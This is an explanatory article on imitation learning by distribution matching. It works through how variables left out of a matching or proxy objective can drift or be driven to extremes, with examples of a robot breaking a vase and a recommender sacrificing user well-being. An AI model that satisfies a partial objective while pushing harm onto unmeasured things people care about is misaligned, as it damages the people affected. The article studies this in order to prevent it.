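# Which variables to match when imitating demonstrated state distributions, and what happens to the rest

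## What it means to match a demonstrated state distribution

Imitation learning trains an agent from recorded behaviour instead of a written goal. The recordings are called demonstrations, the person or program that produced them is the expert, and the agent in training is the learner. One branch of the field, distribution matching, trains the learner to encounter the same situations as the expert, about as often. Someone has to choose which measurements describe a situation, and the training objective includes only those measurements.

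For example, *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) trained a simulated arm with seven joints to push a cylinder across a table to a goal. The training matched five numbers: three coordinates for the tip of the arm and two for the cylinder. The target came from a short handwritten script in which the tip moved in a straight line to the cylinder, and then the tip and cylinder were together at the goal. The arm learned to push, but far less well than standard methods do with the task's own reward.

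If someone deletes the two cylinder coordinates and keeps the rest, the arm can reproduce the target tip movements perfectly without doing the task. The cylinder starts in a new place on every run, so the tip could travel to a spot where the cylinder stood on some other run and then go to the goal without pushing anything. Pooled over many runs, the tip positions would still match the target. What happens to the cylinder then depends partly on physics, since the tip must push the cylinder if it moves through the cylinder's position, and partly on which of the many tip-matching ways of moving the training procedure happens to find.

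### The terms and the objective

A state is a full description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment: for the arm, every joint angle and speed, plus the position of the cylinder. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. It gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. The state distribution of a policy is how often the policy visits each state. Ghasemipour and colleagues define it by a thought experiment: run the policy infinitely many times and count. Many papers call the same thing the occupancy or the state marginal. In symbols, with s_t for the state at step t, a common definition is

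μ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the frequencies add up to one.

A feature map φ takes the full state and returns only the quantities that the designer wants to compare. Those quantities make up the matching space. Variables inside it are matched variables, and everything else is unmatched. In the cut-down version of the arm, φ(s) is the position of the tip, and the cylinder is an unmatched variable. The frequency of a feature value z is the total frequency of all the states that φ sends to it:

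p(z) = Σ μ(s), summed over every s with φ(s) = z

This sum combines all the states with the tip at z, wherever the cylinder is, so it loses the information about the cylinder.

The last ingredient is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_z p(z) log( p(z) / q(z) )

which is zero only when p and q are equal. It isn't symmetric. Say the expert spends 90% of its time in one region and 10% in another, while the learner splits its time evenly. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.37 with the expert's distribution first (the "forward" direction) and about 0.51 with the learner's first (the "reverse" direction). The reverse direction punishes a learner for going where the expert hardly ever goes; the forward direction punishes it for staying away from places the expert visits. A third option, the Jensen-Shannon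 divergence, compares each distribution with the average of the two and so treats them alike.

The whole objective fits on one line:

minimise over policies: D( p_learner(φ(s)), p_expert(φ(s)) )

Here D is any such measure. The state enters only through φ.

### One round of adversarial imitation

For a robot with dozens of continuous variables, nobody can count visits to every state. The common way round this is adversarial imitation, which trains the learner against a discriminator, a classifier whose job is to tell learner data from expert data. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, a survey of imitation without recorded actions, lay out the arithmetic. One round goes like this:

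1. Run the current policy, record the states it passes through, and compute φ(s) for each of them. Do the same for the states in the demonstrations.
2. Train the discriminator c to output a number near 1 for expert data and near 0 for learner data. The best possible discriminator outputs c = p_expert / (p_expert + p_learner) at each point of the matching space.
3. Turn that output into a reward, r = log c − log(1 − c). For the best discriminator this equals log(p_expert / p_learner). If the expert visits a region three times as often as the learner, c is 0.75 and the reward is about 1.1. If the learner is the one that visits three times as often, the reward is about −1.1.
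4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, so that it collects more of this reward. Then go back to the first step, because the learner's distribution has moved and the old reward is out of date.

In practice the discriminator never reaches its optimum; the two networks take turns making small improvements. If the procedure succeeds, the discriminator can do no better than guess, so c is one half and the reward is zero everywhere.

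The discriminator receives φ(s), not s, so two states that differ only in unmatched variables get the same immediate reward. For a given tip position, the reward is the same whether the cylinder stands at the goal or lies on the floor. The cylinder can affect later rewards only by changing how the tip moves, for instance by blocking the arm.

Papers differ in how they label the discriminator's classes and in which divergence they minimise. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016), which started this line of work, reverses the labels used here, so its discriminator's output is high for learner data and the logarithm of that output is a cost. The divergence depends on how the discriminator's output is converted into a reward. The formula in step 3 minimises reverse KL, and the survey presents GAIL that way, but Ho and Ermon's own objective is the Jensen-Shannon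 divergence plus a term that favours randomness in the policy.

### How this differs from copying actions and from writing a reward

The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to predict the demonstrated action from the state. It needs no practice runs, but it only learns what to do in states the expert visited. One wrong action can carry the learner into a state that no demonstration covers, where its next action is little better than a guess, and the errors accumulate. Distribution matching trains on the states the learner reaches, so the learner receives less reward when it drifts away from the expert and can correct for the drift.

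The gap between cloning and distribution matching can be huge. With four demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot, Ghasemipour and colleagues got an average score of 82 from cloning, 6,024 from a reverse-KL matching method and 6,607 from a forward-KL one. Cloning also uses forward KL, but only on actions, so the direction of the divergence can't explain why it scored so far below the forward-KL matching method. The researchers credit the matching of states. However, they kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, a standard protocol that leaves cloning with little to learn from. Cloning can also do better in some respects. On a simple two-joint reaching task, Ho and Ermon found that it needed fewer demonstrations than their own matching method, which also needed about as much practice in the simulator as it had taken to train the expert from a reward.

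The other alternative is to write the reward by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) illustrate the difficulty with highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and pedestrians, and a mild preference for the middle lane, among other things. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently assign a weight to each of these. They report that engineers tend to tweak the weights until the behaviour looks right.

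With matching, the designer doesn't have to set weights but still has to choose the variables. Matching also changes what counts as success. A hand-written reward for having the tip at the goal keeps accumulating for as long as the tip stays there. With matching, the target is a certain share of time at the goal, and in the loop above the reward turns negative once the learner exceeds that share. Whether this makes matching safer than maximising depends a good deal on the unmatched variables.

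### From feature averages to whole distributions

The early methods matched averages. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's true reward, whatever it was, is a weighted sum of known features of the state. They then defined the feature expectations of a policy as the discounted sum of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t) ]

Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, give the example of a maze whose only features are the red, green and blue components of the current cell's colour. With a discount of 0.75, demonstrations that stay mostly on the left, where the cells are green, might have discounted totals of 0.5 red, 3 green and 0.5 blue. A learner matches the demonstrations if its own totals are the same, regardless of which green cells it visits.

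Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for feature weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin is tiny. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features (with weights whose absolute values add up to at most one), and the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then their total rewards differ by at most ε. This holds even if the algorithm never finds the true weights. If the features don't capture part of the true reward, the possible shortfall grows in proportion to the largest value of that part. For an arm whose features leave out the cylinder, the missing part covers the task's entire goal, so the bound guarantees very little.

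The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator with 15 features, five for the car's lane position (including off the road on either side) and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One researcher drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the method learned to imitate all five, including a "nasty" style that hit as many cars as possible. The nasty teacher spent about 12% of the time in collision and the learner about 13%. The match was looser for the middle lane, where the teacher spent 47% of the time and the learner 32%. The algorithm returned a set of policies, and the researchers chose among them by inspection.

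Averages are a weak constraint. For example, driving at a steady 60 gives the same mean speed as alternating between 40 and 80. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) noted that "many policies lead to the same feature counts" and that earlier work had no rule for choosing among them. From all the distributions over paths that match the expert's feature averages, they chose the one with maximum entropy. This is the most random distribution, so it adds no preference that the features don't require. Each path then has a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, and paths with equal rewards are equally likely. They tested this on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. For trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance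 with the real one, against 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

Matching feature averages comes closer to matching the full distribution as the features get finer. If every state has its own yes-or-no feature, the feature expectations are the state distribution, apart from a constant factor. Ho and Ermon criticised older methods because a short list of features often can't express what the expert was trying to do. Their method, GAIL, replaces the list with a discriminator that receives the complete state and action. They also relied on the known result that no two policies share a state-action distribution, so an exact match determines the policy, at least in the states the expert reaches. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL performed as well as the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of expert performance.

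Later work deliberately removed variables again. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) dropped the actions, which a video of an expert doesn't record, and matched pairs of successive states. Ghasemipour and colleagues then matched single states with their method, f-MAX, and noted that one may match only some features of the state, such as the x-y position of a walking robot, based on prior knowledge or for convenience. In *f-IRL* (2020), Ni, Sikchi and colleagues did this with a two-joint arm, matching only the position of its fingertip to a cloud of points around a goal. Their method also produces a fixed reward function that can train a new policy from scratch, which the changing reward of an adversarial loop cannot do. Both groups valued being able to specify a target distribution by hand, without an expert.

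*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation among several interacting agents, still writes GAIL as Jensen-Shannon matching of state-action distributions. Most of the recent changes that Burnwal and colleagues describe concern how this objective is implemented. Some researchers use a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) as the discriminator to make training steadier. Others match in a compressed space learned from video, or estimate the distributions from stored data so that the learner needs no practice runs. The survey lists evaluation and imitation that respects safety constraints among the open problems. Evaluation is difficult because most studies score a learner by its total reward, and a learner can earn a high reward while behaving quite differently from the expert.

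Matching every variable has drawbacks, though it seems cautious. Demonstrations are finite, and Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment an exact match would keep the learner out of every state the demonstrations happen to miss. A learner with a different body or weaker motors may also be unable to reproduce some of the expert's movements. Designers therefore leave some variables unmatched, which raises two questions. The first is what happens to those variables, such as whether the cylinder ends up roughly where the expert would have put it or training pushes it somewhere harmful. The second is how to choose the matching space, given that the objective does not depend on anything outside it.

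## Working out what a perfect match leaves undecided

Suppose a household robot learns from recordings of an expert to carry a cup to a table, past a vase. The designer matches only one variable, whether the cup arrives. The expert and the learner both deliver the cup in 90% of runs, but the expert breaks the vase in 1% of runs and the learner in 40%. For each of them, the chance of breaking the vase is the same whether or not the cup arrives. The learner already meets its training objective perfectly, because the objective doesn't include the vase.

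### Splitting the divergence in two

Write Z for the matched variables and Y for everything else in the state. Let p be the learner's distribution and q the expert's. The probability of a particular z and y together is the probability of z times the probability of y on those occasions when Z = z:

p(z, y) = p(z) p(y|z)

The same goes for q. The logarithm of the ratio between them then splits into a sum:

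log( p(z,y) / q(z,y) ) = log( p(z) / q(z) ) + log( p(y|z) / q(y|z) )

KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side over the states that the learner visits, so taking averages gives

KL( p(z,y) ‖ q(z,y) ) = KL( p(z) ‖ q(z) ) + Σ_z p(z) KL( p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z) )

Textbooks call this the chain rule for KL divergence. The left side is the full comparison of learner and expert. KL(p(z)‖q(z)) is the matched part, the only one that training reduces. The sum over z is the unmatched part, which measures how differently Y turns out for the learner and the expert in the same matched situation, averaged over the situations the learner gets into. Neither part can be negative, so a perfect match on everything implies a perfect match on Z, but matching Z perfectly does not determine the unmatched part.

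For the cup and the vase, the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| Outcome | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Cup delivered, vase intact | 89.1% | 54% |
| Cup delivered, vase broken | 0.9% | 36% |
| Cup not delivered, vase intact | 9.9% | 6% |
| Cup not delivered, vase broken | 0.1% | 4% |

The top two rows add up to 90% in both columns, so the matched part is zero. The unmatched part is

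0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.01) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.99) ≈ 1.18

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. That is a big difference. Someone who watches the learner and can see the vase will typically find that each run multiplies the odds of "this is the learner" by about 3.2, which makes the odds better than 100 to 1 after four runs. A discriminator that receives only the fate of the cup can still do no better than guess, so training stops. If the designer added the vase to the matching space, a broken vase would at this point earn the learner a reward of about −3.7.

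The divergence is 1.18 with the learner's distribution first, but only 0.46 with the expert's first. With the learner's first, it would be 1.23 if the learner broke the vase only on successful deliveries, still in 40% of all runs, and infinite if the expert never broke it. More importantly, the divergence measures how easy it is to tell the learner and the expert apart, not how much harm the learner does. It would still be 1.18 if Y recorded which side of a chair the robot passes, with the same percentages.

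The chain rule also shows that behavioural cloning leaves out the state part of the objective. If Z is the state and Y the action, Ghasemipour and colleagues' cloning objective is exactly the action part of the chain rule, with the expert's distribution first. State matching is the other part of the same objective.

### When physics settles the rest

The unmatched part is automatically zero when Z determines Y. For example, the joint angles of an arm bolted to a table determine the position of its tip, so matching all the angles also matches the tip position. Matching the tip position of an arm with seven joints doesn't guarantee that the angles match, because many sets of angles put the tip in the same place. The unmatched part is also zero when the environment sets Y and the robot can't affect it, as with the weather outside.

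In imitation from video, the recording shows the states but not the actions. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, took Z to be a pair of successive states and Y the action between them. They proved that if the expert and learner have the same body and obey the same physics, the unmatched part is exactly the gap between matching states with actions and matching pairs of states. If only one action can lead from the first state to the second, the pair determines the action and the gap is zero. In a robot hand with redundant joints, many combinations of forces produce the same change of pose, so the gap can be greater than zero. *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) extends the result to physics with a little randomness. The gap still approaches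 zero, provided that only a narrow range of actions can produce a given change of state and that the policies vary smoothly.

Yang and colleagues checked this in a small grid where they could vary the number of ways to make each move, such as walking or jumping to the next square. With one way per move, learners trained with and without the expert's actions earned the same reward. The difference grew as the number of ways increased. Simulated robots showed a similar pattern. On a simple pole-balancing task, GAIL, which also matches actions, scored 200 and the version that matches only pairs of states scored 197.5. On a one-legged hopping robot the scores were about 3,250 and 1,021, and on a four-legged one they were 5,509 and −1,415. We can't attribute all of that difference to the missing actions, because a four-legged robot that scores below zero has probably failed to match the expert's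 states as well.

Yang and colleagues recovered much of the loss without using the expert's actions. Their method reached 3,301 on the hopper and 2,800 on the four-legged robot. It favors randomness in both the actions and the states visited, because they showed that more randomness lowers an upper limit on the gap once the pairs match. This is the same kind of tie-breaker as the maximum-entropy rule from inverse reinforcement learning.

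Tie-breakers like this have side effects. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a rule that counts the randomness of whole paths also credits the learner for randomness in the environment, so the learner leans towards actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes. The later "causal" version counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, but neither version contains any information about how often the expert breaks vases.

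### Matching variables one at a time

Putting a variable into the matching space isn't enough if the comparison handles each variable separately. Consider a car with two matched variables, its speed (slow or fast) and whether a pedestrian is near. Each cell below gives the share of time for the expert and then for the learner:

| | Slow | Fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near | 18% / 6% | 2% / 14% | 20% / 20% |
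| Pedestrian far | 12% / 24% | 68% / 56% | 80% / 80% |
| Total | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | |

The learner and the expert both drive fast 70% of the time and are near a pedestrian 20% of the time. But the expert slows down for pedestrians and the learner ignores them, so the learner spends seven times as long driving fast near one. Comparing speed and pedestrian proximity separately gives a divergence of zero for each, while comparing them jointly gives 0.26 nats.

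Once the totals are fixed, one number in this table is still free, the share of time spent both fast and near a pedestrian. It can be anything from 0 to 20%, and the expert's value is 2%. The number of free values grows quickly with more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, with 1,023 free probabilities. Matching each variable separately imposes ten constraints, which leaves 1,013 values free.

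Older methods matched feature averages. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, matching the averages of the lane and distance features fixes how often the car uses each lane and how often it follows at each distance, but not how often it tailgates in the left lane.

Cook (2025), in *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, breaks the divergence down exactly when the reference variables are independent and all have the same distribution. The divergence is then the sum of the one-variable mismatches plus a term for the dependence among the variables being tested. One of Cook's examples amounts to drawing three balls without replacement from six, two of each of three colours. Each draw on its own is equally likely to be any colour, as with independent draws, so the one-variable mismatches are all zero. The joint divergence is still 0.248 bits (about 0.17 nats), of which 0.189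 bits come from pairs of draws and 0.059 appear only when all three are considered together. An expert driver's speed depends on pedestrians, so Cook's formula doesn't apply to the table above, and a designer there has to compare the variables jointly. Even a joint match at each moment leaves out the order of the moments.

### When an undecided variable costs anything

An undecided variable matters only if the true reward, meaning what the people concerned want, depends on it. For example, hardly anyone minds which side of a chair the robot passes.

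Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s). Gleave and Toyer show in one line what follows. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so a policy's expected total reward is

w · μ(π)

where μ(π), with a policy in the brackets, is the list of the policy's feature expectations. This is why equal feature expectations guarantee equal reward in the method of Abbeel and Ng, whatever the weights are. The condition is that the true reward lies in the span of the matched features, which means that some weighted sum of those features equals it.

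Whether the robot meets this condition depends on the penalty for breaking a vase. If the reward is 1 for delivering a cup and the penalty is 5 for breaking a vase, the expert averages 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 per run and the learner averages 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. If there is no penalty, both average 0.9. The unmatched divergence is 1.18 nats in either case.

In the car example, the learner can do worse than the expert even though it matches both variables. Suppose the true reward is a penalty of 10 for driving fast near a pedestrian. No weighted sum of "fast" and "near" gives this penalty, because weights that make the sum zero in the other three cells of the table also make it zero in that one. The expert loses 0.2 on average and the learner loses 1.4. If the learner also matches the feature "fast and near", the penalty becomes a weighted sum of matched features, and the one free number in the table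 is fixed.

If the learner matches the whole distribution of Z, its expected reward equals the expert's whenever the true reward is a function of Z, even if that function is not a weighted sum. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats both cases together. The designer chooses a class of candidate reward functions, a discriminator picks the one on which learner and expert differ most, and the learner tries to shrink that difference. If the class covers the true reward and the largest remaining difference averages ε per step, then over T steps the learner falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to εT.

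In general, the bound can't be much better than that. Swamy and colleagues prove this with a small example where one wrong action at the start puts the learner in a state it can never leave, where it loses reward at every later step. A learner that makes this mistake with probability ε ends up about εT worse than the expert. So even with the right class of functions, small mismatches add up over long runs. If every function in the class depends on Z alone and the true reward depends on Y, the bound doesn't apply.

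Falling outside the span doesn't necessarily lower the true reward, however. If the feature list omits the tip's position but the joint angles fully determine it, exactly matching the whole distribution of the angles still preserves a reward for tip position. An undecided variable Y can lower the true reward only if that reward depends on Y even when Z is known, and the learner can change Y without disturbing its match on Z.

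### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much of the true reward depends on features that the learner lacks. They assume that the true reward is w*·φ(s), with w* scaled to length 1. The learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix that they call the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A deletes some of the features.

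A difference v between two policies' feature expectations is invisible to the learner if Av = 0. The teaching risk ρ is the largest reward difference that an invisible v of length at most 1 can carry:

ρ = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

It runs from 0, when the true reward doesn't depend on anything hidden, to 1, when the reward depends only on what is hidden. If A deletes features, the value is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of the deleted features.

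Now let the learner imitate a teacher, and suppose that their feature expectations, as the learner measures them, differ by less than ε. Haug and colleagues prove that their true rewards differ by less than

ε / σ(A) + ρ · diam μ(Π)

Here σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any difference that has no invisible component. It equals 1 if A only deletes features. Π is the set of all policies, and diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, so it measures how differently an agent could behave in this environment.

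The proof divides the difference between teacher and learner into a visible part and an invisible part. The visible part has length at most ε/σ(A), and because w* has length 1, it adds at most ε/σ(A) to the reward difference. The invisible part can be as long as the environment allows, and each unit of its length adds at most ρ. More training can shrink ε, but it does not change the term with ρ.

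### A row of five cells

To illustrate the problem, Haug and colleagues use a row of five cells. An agent starts in a random cell and at every step must move one cell left or right without leaving the row. From left to right, the cells' rewards before scaling are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy is to move right and then alternate between cells 4 and 5.

The learner can observe only whether it is in the middle cell. It can match the expert perfectly by mirroring the expert's policy, heading left and then moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2. Both policies pass through the middle cell from three of the five starting cells, after the same numbers of steps, and never return to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert's policy earns about 6.2 on average and its mirror image about −6.2. All the non-zero weights belong to hidden cells, so ρ = 1.

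A worse demonstration would be safer here. If the teacher goes to the middle and then shuttles between cells 3 and 4, it earns only about 2.1, but the worst case is much milder because the only other fixed policy with the same record in the middle cell shuttles between cells 2 and 3 and earns about −2.1.

After scaling, the squared weights of the five cells are 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The teaching risk for other sets of observed cells follows directly:

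| Cells the learner observes | Squared weight still hidden | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3, 5 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.4 | 0.63 |

Revealing cell 5 alone lowers the risk more than revealing cells 2 and 4 together, and a learner that observes cells 1, 3 and 5 has a lower risk than one that observes four cells but not cell 5. The number of unmatched variables is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Leaving out a single variable that carries most of the true reward can ruin the result, even though leaving out a hundred that the reward ignores does no harm. Haug and colleagues use this to decide which features to reveal first.

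The table also shows how pessimistic ρ can be, because its definition doesn't account for how the environment works. A learner that matches cells 1 to 4 exactly has also matched cell 5, since the agent must always be in some cell, yet ρ is still 0.63. If the learner that observes only the middle also observes cell 5, ρ is still 0.77, even though matching the expert's time in cell 5 is enough to make the learner act as the expert does everywhere. The expert spends as much time in cell 5 as the rules permit, and a learner can equal that only by heading right from every cell.

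Haug and colleagues got similar results in larger experiments, which used grids of 20 by 20 cells with 100 features and gave learners random worldviews. As ρ fell, the learners' performance varied less, as expected of a measure of worst-case risk. But many learners did well at fairly high values of ρ, and the researchers call their bound overly conservative. A high ρ hurt performance less when later rewards counted nearly as much as early ones, because the learner had time to reach even a distant good cell. A low ρ is therefore reassuring, but when ρ is high it is worth looking more closely at what the learner can change.

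The theory has two more serious limits. It covers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and Haug and colleagues left other kinds to future work. Computing ρ also requires the true weights, but designers usually turn to imitation because they can't write those weights down. The demonstrations don't supply them either. An expert who breaks the vase in 1% of runs may be taking care not to break it, or may prefer a route that doesn't go near it. Gleave and Toyer note that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, and that asking people to compare pairs of behaviours can avoid this ambiguity but takes more effort from them.

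A designer can compute ρ for a range of plausible weights. The features need sensible units first, because recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres divides its weight by 100 and changes ρ. For the robot with the cup, with "delivered" and "broken" as yes-or-no features and the vase hidden, ρ is 0.98 if the penalty for a broken vase is five times the reward for a delivery, and 0.10 if the penalty is a tenth of the reward. A designer who can't rule out the larger penalty should treat the vase as part of the task.

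## Whether unmatched variables drift or are pushed to extremes

The household robot in the cup example could match the expert's deliveries perfectly whether it breaks the vase in 40% of runs, in all of them or in none. To judge the design, we need some idea of which outcome training tends to produce. The computer scientist Stuart Russell took a well-known pessimistic view in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), warning that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

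### Maximising a partial objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this claim. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes, and people would like more of each. An agent maximises a proxy, a stand-in for what people want, which depends on only some of the attributes. The proof needs three assumptions (and neither the proxy nor the cost may jump suddenly):

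- The proxy rises whenever one of its attributes rises and the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited. More of any attribute costs more, and the agent can't go over budget.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor.

If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy, and use them to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be within the resource limit and have a higher proxy value, so the agent would not have settled on the original one.

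Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the minimum for each attribute is zero, the best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the researchers' simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two attributes they used as the proxy.

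### When reaching the floor does harm

An omitted attribute at its floor isn't always a disaster. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through an example with two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. Neither can go below zero, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True utility is x + y. The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises x alone ends up at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, because 2^4.25 is about 19 and 2^0 is 1. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the agent starts from x = y = 3, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it starts from x = y = 2, even though beauty (y) drops to 0.

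Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition for harm that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any utility level u, the states that are within budget and have a true utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set when the floors on attributes are ignored. Roughly, this means that trading one attribute for another indefinitely must eventually push true utility below u. Maximising any incomplete proxy then takes true utility down to u or lower, however low u is, as long as the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

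Neth considers this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the real floors may not be that low. The example satisfies Compactness, yet the agent that starts from x = y = 2 does a little good. The condition is too strong because it excludes every true utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can still do harm under such functions. For example, replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) ranks all the states in the same order but keeps utility above zero. Compactness then fails, although the agent ends up in the same corner.

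Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state where true utility is at its highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best state.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its floor at the start, and every affordable state where that feature is at its floor is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

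The example meets Minimal Balance wherever the agent starts. It meets Actual Balance from x = y = 3 but not from x = y = 2. Both conditions concern only the state where optimisation ends, so a designer can't use them to predict when the damage begins.

Including every attribute in the proxy doesn't rule out harm either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Suppose the possible states are bounded, and in one bad state no attribute can rise unless another falls. Then maximising some proxy of this kind leads to that state. In one example, a restaurant agent maximises a proxy that rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some trade-off rates, it serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction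 completely.

Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. In Neth's example, the weights would have to be badly wrong to push y to zero, which happens only when x has at least 19 times the weight of y. An agent that maximises 3x + y reaches x ≈ 3.91 and y ≈ 2.32, where true utility is 6.23, not far below the best possible 6.64.

### Why a match stops pushing

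The proof about omitted attributes relies on the agent always having a use for more budget, because more x is always better. In matching, more x isn't always better. Neth uses the budget above only to illustrate maximising, but the example can be extended to matching. Suppose the expert always has x = 3. A learner at x = 3 has used 8 of the 20 units, and y can be anything from 0 to about 3.58. Lowering y would free some of the budget, but the learner has no use for it, since raising x above 3 would make the match worse.

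| Objective | x | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise x | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Match x = 3 | 3 | 0 to 3.58 | 3 to 6.58 |
| Match x = 4 | 4 | 0 to 2 | 4 to 6 |

Matching therefore removes the pressure towards y = 0, but y = 0 remains possible. In the worst case, a learner that matches x = 3 has a true utility of 3, which is lower than the maximiser's. An expert with the same budget would also have a y within the permitted range, but matching x doesn't make the learner choose the same value.

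Training can still move y before x is matched. A learner that starts at x = 2 and y = 4 and has to match x = 4 must reduce y to 2 or less on the way. Once x matches, the objective no longer pushes y down.

Something similar happens in on-policy distillation, a way of training language models. The learner writes a response, and at each point in it a second model, the teacher, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training brings the learner's probabilities closer to the teacher's. It therefore matches actions in the situations the learner itself reaches, and leaves unmatched whether the response succeeds at its task. With the teacher's distribution first in the KL divergence, the downward pressure on each token is the learner's probability minus the teacher's. A token becomes less likely whenever the learner gives it a higher probability than the teacher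 does, even if choosing it led to success.

*Beyond the Teacher* (2026) measured the effect on language models acting as agents. In a learner from the Qwen family, successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from an average probability of 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates. The learner then began to fail at tasks it had previously solved. Of 25 decisive actions tracked, 22 lost half their probability within five updates. The objective, rather than random drift, made the unmatched variable worse as the learner got closer to the teacher on the matched one.

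### Matching as a substitute for maximising

Because a match has a finite target, some people favour distribution matching as a safer replacement for maximising, even when there is no expert to imitate. The designer converts a reward r(s) into a target distribution q(s) proportional to e^r(s). The agent then tries to bring its own state distribution p close to the target. The divergence is

KL(p‖q) = −(average reward under p) − H(p) + a constant

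where H(p), the entropy, measures how spread out p is. Minimising the divergence is thus the same as maximising reward plus entropy. The agent divides its time among many acceptable states instead of seeking out the single best one, and if the reward contains a mistake, the single best state is a likely place for it to do damage.

In Neth's example, a reward of x gives a target distribution that covers all the feasible states in proportion to e^x. An agent that matches it averages about 3.0 for x and 1.6 for y, so its true utility is about 4.6, compared with 4.25 for the maximiser. The improvement depends on how the designer scales the reward. If the reward is 100x, nearly all of the target distribution lies close to the corner the maximiser chooses.

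The target also has to cover the whole state. Here it includes y, spread evenly over the range each value of x allows. A learner that matches only the x part of the target could again always leave y at zero. This is therefore a good argument for matching broad distributions over the whole state, but it is much less reassuring about unmatched variables.

### Targets out of reach and added rewards

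Matching can turn back into maximising if the learner can't reach the target. Suppose the expert has a bigger budget and always has x = 5, while the learner can only reach 4.25. If the measure of mismatch shrinks as x approaches 5, the learner minimises it by raising x to 4.25, which forces y to zero. A small humanoid robot imitating an athlete's running speed could be in this position, and might sacrifice balance or strain its motors for a little more speed. If the designer lowers the target from 5 to 4, y can be as high as 2.

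The arithmetic is certain, but what it implies for robots is only an argument. That implication also depends on how the difference between the distributions is measured. The KL divergence between a learner that is always at 4 and an expert that is always at 5 is infinite, and it remains infinite if the learner moves to 4.25, so it gives the learner no direction to move in. Some spread in the two distributions, or a discriminator that changes gradually between them, restores the pull towards the limit.

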